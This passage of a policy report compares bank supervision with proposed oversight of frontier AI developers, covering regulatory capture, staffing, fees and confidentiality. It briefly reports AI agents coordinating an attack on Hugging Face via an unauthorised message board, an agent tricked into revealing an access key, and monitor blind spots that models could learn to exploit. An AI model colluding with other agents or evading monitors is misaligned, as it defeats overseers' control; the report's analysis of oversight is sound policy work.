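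It found that the OCC did not require examiners to record the internal debates, or the conversations with a bank, that led to important decisions, and that it made them delete drafts of key documents. An investigator might therefore find no trace of a serious criticism that was removed between the first draft and the final letter. Managers did not have to check for conflicts of interest when they assigned staff to a bank, because the OCC relied on employees to report them. The Federal Reserve's scheduling system, by contrast, alerts managers to conflicts automatically.

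Between 2015 and 2017, 86 OCC employees reported that they were leaving for a bank or a related company, and 59 of them had learned of the job through personal connections or an approach from the bank. When an examiner joins a bank she recently examined, another examiner is supposed to check her past work for signs of favouritism. The OCC did 16 of these checks, and one raised possible ethics violations. It skipped the check for three people who had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year.

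One suspicious case in 16 does not suggest widespread corruption, but the checks could only detect favours that left evidence in the files, and the files were incomplete. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three. It may have changed some of these practices since 2019. An AI agency could avoid these weaknesses cheaply by keeping drafts, logging contacts with companies and automatically checking for conflicts of interest from the start.

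### Moves between regulators and banks

A common theory is that officials go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. If this quid pro quo were common, fewer officials should move to private jobs when their agencies are strict. Another theory, called "schooling", is that banks hire former officials for their knowledge of the rules. That knowledge is worth more when enforcement is strict, so more officials should leave at such times.

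*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested these predictions with about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. It compared career moves from 1988 to 2013 with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More people left for the private sector when and where enforcement was heavy, which fits the schooling theory better. Many more also joined the agencies at those times.

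The evidence cannot rule out that some examiners trade leniency for jobs. The researchers counted only public enforcement actions, but an examiner could also do a bank a favour by not writing up a private finding. A few corrupt examiners would also not show up in data on 34,000 careers. Lucca and colleagues call the test somewhat naive. Schooling can also do harm, since officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to make the rules complicated.

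Investors seem to think former regulators are valuable. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, which covers executives from 2001 to 2015, reports that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced such a hire. For a firm worth $50 billion, that is $300 million. The gain could reflect expected favours or real expertise.

Lucca and colleagues' findings on staff retention are more troubling for an AI agency. The median regulator stayed six years, but those with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than those without one. About 88% of people who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. Departures also rose when the economy was strong, so an AI agency might lose the most staff during a boom, when developers were expanding fastest and most needed watching.

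Completely barring former officials from industry could make this worse. Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study, told PBS that a ban would be devastating for agencies that already struggle to keep skilled people. Many good applicants would not take a supervisory job if it ruled out a later career in industry.

### Eight safeguards

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists eight ways to limit capture. Some would be harder to use if only three to six companies were at the frontier.

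| Safeguard | Use in banking | Main cost | With three to six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation at least every five years | The OCC moves the heads of its large-bank teams | New heads need time to learn the firm | Workable, but staff soon run out of new companies |
| Off-site work | Usual in Britain | Fewer informal conversations | Workable, except for tests that need the weights |
| Cooling-off periods before joining a supervised firm | One year for senior American examiners | Fewer applicants | Hard, because there are few other employers |
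| Horizontal examinations | The Federal Reserve, now only with special approval | Staff time and slower answers | Works well |
| Overlapping agencies | The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC | Duplicate work and conflicting demands | Hard, because the agencies would compete for the same experts |
| Peer review | Foreign supervisors' 2013 review of the OCC | More people see company secrets | Workable, perhaps with another country's AI institute |
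| Varied hiring | Teams combine examiners with specialists | Longer training | Works well and widens the pool |
| A devil's advocate | No standard role; the Federal Reserve's procedure for dissent is the closest | Some delay | Works well, since one person can serve several teams |

How well rotation works depends on its details. The heads of the OCC's large-bank teams must change banks every five years, but the team leads below them can stay for ten and then move to a different subject at the same bank. In AI, three years would be a better limit than five. Much of what a supervisor knows about particular models will be out of date by then anyway, and a few months' overlap with her successor would let her pass on what she knows about the company's people and systems. But rotation would do little to keep supervisors from adopting an outlook that all the developers share.

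Regulators can also easily abandon off-site work. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, dropped a plan to move the agency's examiners out of large banks' offices.

American cooling-off rules are narrow. A senior examiner who has led the supervision of a bank for at least two of her last 12 months may not take pay from that bank for a year, but she can join a rival the next day. A similar rule would do little in AI, because every developer wants the same skills. Wills suggests a wait of several years, but if that applied to every frontier developer, it would shut supervisors out of much of their profession. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year ban on joining any frontier developer, with the agency paying half of the leaver's salary. For someone on $400,000, the agency would pay $200,000.

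Rules about past employers would also affect a small agency more than a large one. The OCC does not let new examiners work on any bank that employed them in the previous two years, and it generally forbids its staff to own bank shares. Under the same rules, if 30 of an AI agency's first 90 technical staff came from one developer, those 30 could not work on that company for two years. Some might also own shares that they could not easily sell. The agency would have to avoid hiring too many people from any one developer.

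Overlapping agencies are harder to capture because a company has to win over several sets of officials. But three full agencies would need three times as many experts as one. A second body of perhaps ten people, with the right to reopen any decision, would provide much of the same protection.

Peer review has changed a supervisor's goals at least once. In 2013, reviewers questioned the goal of keeping national banks competitive in the OCC's vision statement, and the OCC then revised the statement. An AI agency would face the same conflict between supervising an industry and promoting it if its government also asked it to help domestic developers beat foreign ones.

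Varied hiring and a devil's advocate offer the most protection against capture for the least money. Accident investigators, security engineers and biologists are less likely than former AI researchers to share developers' outlook and friends. A devil's advocate has to argue against the team's view, and needs some formal power because a warning alone can be ignored. Kwak recalls that in 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned a Federal Reserve conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him and policy did not change. An AI agency could require its decision-makers to answer the devil's advocate in writing before they closed a serious case.

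### What a staff of 130 would cost

Suppose an agency assigns 20 dedicated staff to each of five developers and has another 30 specialists who work across all five. Twenty is close to the number of Federal Reserve staff who used to supervise a typical large firm, and it leaves room for training and rotation. The salaries are assumptions.

| Group | Staff | Average salary | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
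| Technical staff in the dedicated teams | 60 | $400,000 | $24 million |
| Other staff in the dedicated teams | 40 | $200,000 | $8 million |
| Shared technical specialists | 30 | $400,000 | $12 million |
| Total | 130 | | $44 million |

If benefits, offices and security added 50% to salary costs, and computing for tests cost $30 million, the agency would need $96 million a year. By comparison, the OCC's budget has exceeded $1 billion a year for more than a decade. In March 2018, the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, or about 36 per bank, not counting examiners from other agencies.

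Developers might offer the same technical experts $1 million a year. If the agency matched that, its yearly cost would rise to about $177 million, still a small fraction of what the country spends on supervising banks. Congress would have to allow salaries far above normal government pay, which would be unpopular. Congress already lets the bank regulators set their own pay scales, though at far lower levels.

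Finding 90 suitable technical experts, more than three times METR's technical staff, would be harder than paying them. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, so a government can recruit on this scale, but most of them do research and testing, not continuous supervision of a company. If an agency hired 90 experts at once and they left as quickly as the more recent bank regulators did, it would lose about 32 of them within three years and have to replace about 11 a year.

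Wills thinks governments can partly make up for lower pay by offering the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. This should attract some people, since METR already recruits experts who could work for developers. But an agency that could only write advisory letters would have less to offer them, so weak legal powers would also make hiring harder.

### Who pays the supervisors

Governments commonly charge firms for the cost of supervising them. New York's RAISE Act, published on the State Senate's website, will do this for AI by requiring large frontier developers to pay proportionate shares of the cost of running the new oversight office. Every three months, developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it will need staff who understand the technology.

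Funding supervisors through fees becomes dangerous when firms can switch to a more lenient supervisor. According to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions until Congress abolished it after the financial crisis, seemed to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. It let one lender, IndyMac, backdate new capital so that the company looked healthier than it was.

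An AI agency would depend on fees from only a few companies. If five developers split $96 million equally, each would pay $19.2 million. If one moved abroad or merged with a rival, the other four would have to pay $24 million each, or the agency would have to cut its staff. A law could stop companies from using this as a threat by guaranteeing the agency's budget and letting the Treasury cover any shortfall until the next year's fees.

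Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body under government oversight, which could pay market wages. Each member company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. The paper argues that every form of regulation risks capture, including the current system with its private lobbying. That is true, but board seats would give companies influence over their own supervisor's budget and leadership. Congress could get the same hiring benefit by letting a public agency pay market wages.

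Other proposals would license private organisations that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against this and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Competing certifiers would have an incentive to be lenient, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision did, because a developer could switch to another certifier after a harsh report.

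### Supervisors who demand too much

A supervisor can also fail the public by being too strict. Congress will want to know why she approved a model that caused a disaster, but the people a useful model would have helped will probably never know that she delayed it for three months.

Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 2,000 deaths a year, so delaying it three months for more tests would lead to about 500 deaths. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and that the tests would halve that chance. On average the delay would save 50 lives, a tenth of the number lost by waiting. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the delay would save 500 lives, about as many as it lost. Existing methods cannot reliably tell these two risks apart, so the supervisor could easily end up deciding out of fear of blame.

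The closely supervised banks in Hirtle's study did not lose profits or growth, which is fairly reassuring. But bank supervisors seldom hold back an entire product that millions of people are waiting for, so an AI supervisor's mistakes could do the public more harm.

The agency's recruits might also lean towards caution. Kwak cites the view that people who seek work at an environmental agency probably have strong opinions about protecting the environment. Similarly, an AI safety agency would probably attract people who are unusually worried about AI. That would make them harder for developers to capture, but also more likely to overlook the benefits of a release. The devil's advocate should therefore argue for release whenever the team wants a delay.

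Strict requirements can even be a form of capture, because large developers might welcome demands that keep smaller competitors out. A set of tests that costs $5 million takes 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 5% of the budget of a rival that spends $100 million. Supervisors could reduce this problem by basing their demands on what a model can do and by running some of the tests themselves at public expense.

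Before ordering a delay, supervisors should also have to estimate in writing what the public would lose by waiting and what the extra tests might reveal. The agency could later check how often those tests had changed a decision. If the tests had not changed a decision in 20 delays in a row, the agency would have good reason to try shorter ones.

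## Confidential supervision and public evidence

Under US law, most of what passes between a bank and its supervisors is confidential supervisory information, so outsiders usually cannot read a supervisor's findings. This makes it harder for them to tell when she has been too lenient or too strict. Anyone who wants to copy bank supervision for AI has to decide how much of this secrecy to keep.

### What a bank may not reveal

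Confidential supervisory information covers examination reports, ratings, findings and supervisory letters, and any other document that reveals their contents. It does not cover papers that a bank writes for its own business. The bank with the energy desk could publish the desk's daily position reports, but the letter about the desk's 14 improper approvals belongs to the Federal Reserve, even though the bank has a copy. The bank may show the letter to its directors and staff and, on certain conditions, to its lawyers and auditors. It needs the Federal Reserve's permission to show it to anyone else, and a person who discloses it without permission can be prosecuted.

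The ban covers good ratings too. If banks could reveal their ratings, those with the best rating would advertise it, and customers would become suspicious of any bank that didn't. Banks with the next-best rating would then publish theirs to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and customers would soon learn almost as much from a bank's silence as from a published rating.

The agencies publish some of their work. They must normally release formal enforcement orders, and the Federal Reserve gives the total number of findings outstanding at the eight largest banks, though not the number at each. The Federal Reserve has also posted eight of the manuals its staff use to supervise those banks, after removing confidential supervisory information. The manuals describe how staff propose and approve a rating, but the ratings of individual banks, such as Citigroup, are not public.

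### Candour, trade secrets and runs

Bank supervisors defend confidentiality partly because bankers speak more freely when their comments won't be made public. Supervisors also see information that rivals could exploit if it were disclosed, such as trading positions, customer files and merger plans.

Fear of a run is the reason for confidentiality that is specific to banking. The first depositors to leave a weak bank get all their money, while those who wait may not, so even a depositor who thinks the bank is probably sound has a reason to hurry. A published downgrade could therefore make a bank fail over a weakness it could have fixed.

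The fear that publishing supervisory findings will set off a bank run is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress test results for 19 large banks, showing that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital. Markets calmed, partly because the government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. The ECB has published individual banks' extra capital requirements since 2020 without setting off a run.

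The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot judge the supervisor. The Federal Reserve released its files on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. The files showed that the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. If Congress had known that a year earlier, it could have asked why the supervisors were not doing more. Secrecy also hides successes, since a supervisor who quietly persuades a bank to change course gets no public credit.

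### Which reasons apply to AI developers

An AI developer has no depositors. Its customers might cancel their subscriptions after a bad report, but they gain nothing by leaving before everyone else, because the model works just as well for those who stay. That removes most of the reason to forbid a developer from revealing its own rating. If careful developers published their ratings and people began to suspect those that didn't, the public would be better informed and no company would suddenly collapse.

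For AI developers, the dangers of disclosure are different from a bank run. Anthropic lists details of computing power and training among the information it considers commercially sensitive. Keeping these details secret helps the company protect its lead, but it may also benefit the public, because there would be less time for safety work if every developer copied the fastest one's methods. An outsider cannot tell whether a paragraph was redacted to protect the company's lead or to protect the public.

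Publishing some findings would help attackers. If supervisors discovered that a company's monitor did not check commands written in one programming language, a thief could learn from a public report how to avoid detection. The company's own models might learn it too, since developers train them on text from the internet. This danger mostly ends when the company repairs the fault, so it justifies delaying publication but not permanent secrecy. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish.

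Findings can also move a company's share price. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR's November assessment appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever. The price might rise on news that a developer is improving its models twice as fast, or fall on news of a failed safeguard. Neither effect is a good reason to withhold a finding. The supervisor can release it to all investors at the same time, and the law can forbid her staff to trade on what they know.

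### What Anthropic removed in November

In the November assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the evidence for a risk was also a trade secret. The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information.

METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

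Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it and, according to Brinsa, said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can examine the benchmark index behind the estimate that progress had roughly doubled. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers can therefore check much less of the argument about the next year than of the argument about the past one. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to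 put it together, so a second opinion on that evidence would be especially useful.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. This would give elected officials the evidence without revealing it to rivals, provided nobody in Congress leaked it.

Another investigation lost far less to redaction. After OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The subject probably explains much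 of the difference. The messages agents sent each other in July don't teach readers how to train a better model, whereas detailed evidence about faster research is close to a set of instructions for it.

Marking redactions is much better than making them silently, because it lets readers tell a weak argument from a censored one. The evaluator can also judge the redactions. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

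A bank supervisor owns the confidential information from its supervision and can keep it even from the bank's shareholders, whereas in METR's arrangement the company decides what stays secret. A developer could therefore publicise a reassuring conclusion and remove evidence that would lead other experts to doubt it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers must rely on the word of METR and the company.

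### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers can form their own views. She accepts that readers will still have to trust investigators not to lie, and that some redaction is unavoidable. She helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and admits that the team described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

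Her first argument is that developers would learn from each other. To copy a rival's method for monitoring AI agents, a company needs enough detail to try it on its own systems. Competitors face social and legal difficulties in sharing such details privately, and attempts to set up a programme for this have struggled. Researchers therefore read whatever other companies publish, which is seldom detailed enough.

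Publication would also let scientists outside the companies, who now know too little to contribute much, help set safety standards. Cotra expects them to weigh safety against speed differently, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they would gain much less from faster progress than a developer's employees would.

Finally, outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends three months inside a company and reports only that the risk is low, nobody outside can tell whether her investigation was careful, lazy or friendly. If she has to publish her evidence and methods, other scientists can find the mistakes. Secrecy causes the same problem in banking, where outsiders often learn how well supervisors did their job only after a bank has failed.

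Cotra's argument about learning is strongest for safeguards, because describing a good monitor helps rivals become safer. It is weakest for research speed, because rivals can use a description of how AI designs better training runs to become faster. Her argument about judging evaluators applies to both, but METR's November assessment, which her colleagues published six weeks after her essay, could only partly satisfy it.

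A bank supervisor would reply that firms share more when what they say stays confidential. Suppose an engineer suspects that a monitor missed something last month but has no proof. She might mention it to a supervisor in confidence. If her remark could appear in a public report, the company's lawyers would want to attend the conversation, and she would probably say only what she could prove. The supervisor would then miss a hint that should have started an investigation, without anyone realizing it.

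American courts accept a version of this argument. When someone sues a bank, courts generally let bank agencies withhold their opinions and recommendations about it unless the plaintiff shows good cause, but they give facts much less protection. METR was in almost the opposite position in November, when it could publish its opinions but not many of the facts behind them.

The weight candour deserves depends on the supervisor's powers. METR cannot compel anyone to answer, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa reports that the company still gave METR more access than it had expected. Anthropic would probably have shared less if it could not have removed sensitive details before publication. An agency that could demand documents by law would depend less on goodwill, but it would still need employees to volunteer things it did not know to ask about. It should therefore protect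 what they say in interviews more strictly than what it finds in the company's records.

### The supervisor as a target

Someone may try to steal the information a supervisor keeps secret. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to its officials' emails, which included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. An AI supervisor would hold secrets that criminals and foreign governments might want even more.

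METR (2026) describes two incidents at its organisation. In March, one of its researchers, who had no access to sensitive data, was running AI agents on a personal server. A fault in an app written with AI silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent to reveal the key it used to access an AI company's public models. The attacker then used the key to spend about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily and the credits were free, with no spending limit.

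In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began a longer campaign against METR. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database of evaluation records open to searches, and the database mistakenly included some output from private AI models. The hackers probed this opening in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered how to exploit it. An independent security researcher did, and reported it to METR, which paid a reward.

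METR called both incidents near misses, hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It deserves credit for publishing an account that other evaluators can learn from. Both incidents began with ordinary carelessness at an organisation that already had strict rules for sensitive data, so a new agency should expect to make similar mistakes.

The danger grows if one agency holds every developer's secrets. Suppose each of five developers has a 3% chance a year of losing its most valuable secrets. If the agency keeps copies and is just as likely to lose them, each developer's risk rises to 5.9%, and a single theft from the agency exposes all five. If the agency's risk is only 1%, each developer's rises to about 4.0%.

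If supervisors examine model weights only on the company's premises, the weights cannot be stolen from the agency. But that rule would not have prevented either incident at METR, which involved a key and a database. METR's most sensitive category of data includes information about how companies design and train their models, when they plan to release them and what has gone wrong internally, much of which is brief enough to write in a notebook.

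Supervisors should therefore also read the most sensitive documents on the company's machines and take away only the notes they need. In case the company later alters a document that supported a finding, the agency could keep a digital fingerprint of each document, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits it. A law could require the company to preserve the original, and the agency could use the fingerprint to check that it had. A thief could not use the fingerprint to read the document.

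### Three ways to handle findings

The table compares full secrecy with two more open designs.

| | Full secrecy | Publication with marked redactions | Secret findings with delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | Bank ratings | METR's November assessment | Federal Reserve emergency loans to banks, published about two years later |
| Candour | Highest | Lower, unless interviews stay confidential | Fairly high, if people trust the delay |
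| Help to rivals and attackers | Least | Depends on who chooses the redactions | Little, if the delay is long enough |
| Outsiders' ability to judge the supervisor | Poor until something fails | Partial, but immediate | Good, but late |
| What other developers learn | Only what the supervisor passes on | Some current methods | Full methods, perhaps outdated |

Full secrecy is the least suitable option for AI. Its special justification in banking is that disclosure could cause a run, which is not a risk for AI developers, and an AI supervisor has no long record to give the public reason to trust her. Releasing evidence after a delay is more useful, but the length of the delay matters. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about threefold in six months and about a hundredfold in two years. Evidence released after two years could show whether a supervisor had been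 competent, but it would come far too late to inform a decision about current models.

The two open designs work best together. Suppose a supervisor finds that a developer left its monitor off for nine days. Within a month, she could announce how long the failure lasted and what correction she ordered, marking where she had withheld the explanation of how someone could have exploited it. She could publish that explanation 90 days after the repair. Details that might speed up rivals could stay secret for a year, and longer only if the company persuaded a judge that releasing them would still be harmful. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon should stay secret permanently.

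The agency should decide what to redact after hearing the company's objections. It could then hide its own mistakes by claiming to protect the company's trade secrets, as a bank supervisor can today. An inspector general with access to the full report could guard against that by stating publicly whether each redaction matched the reason given for it.
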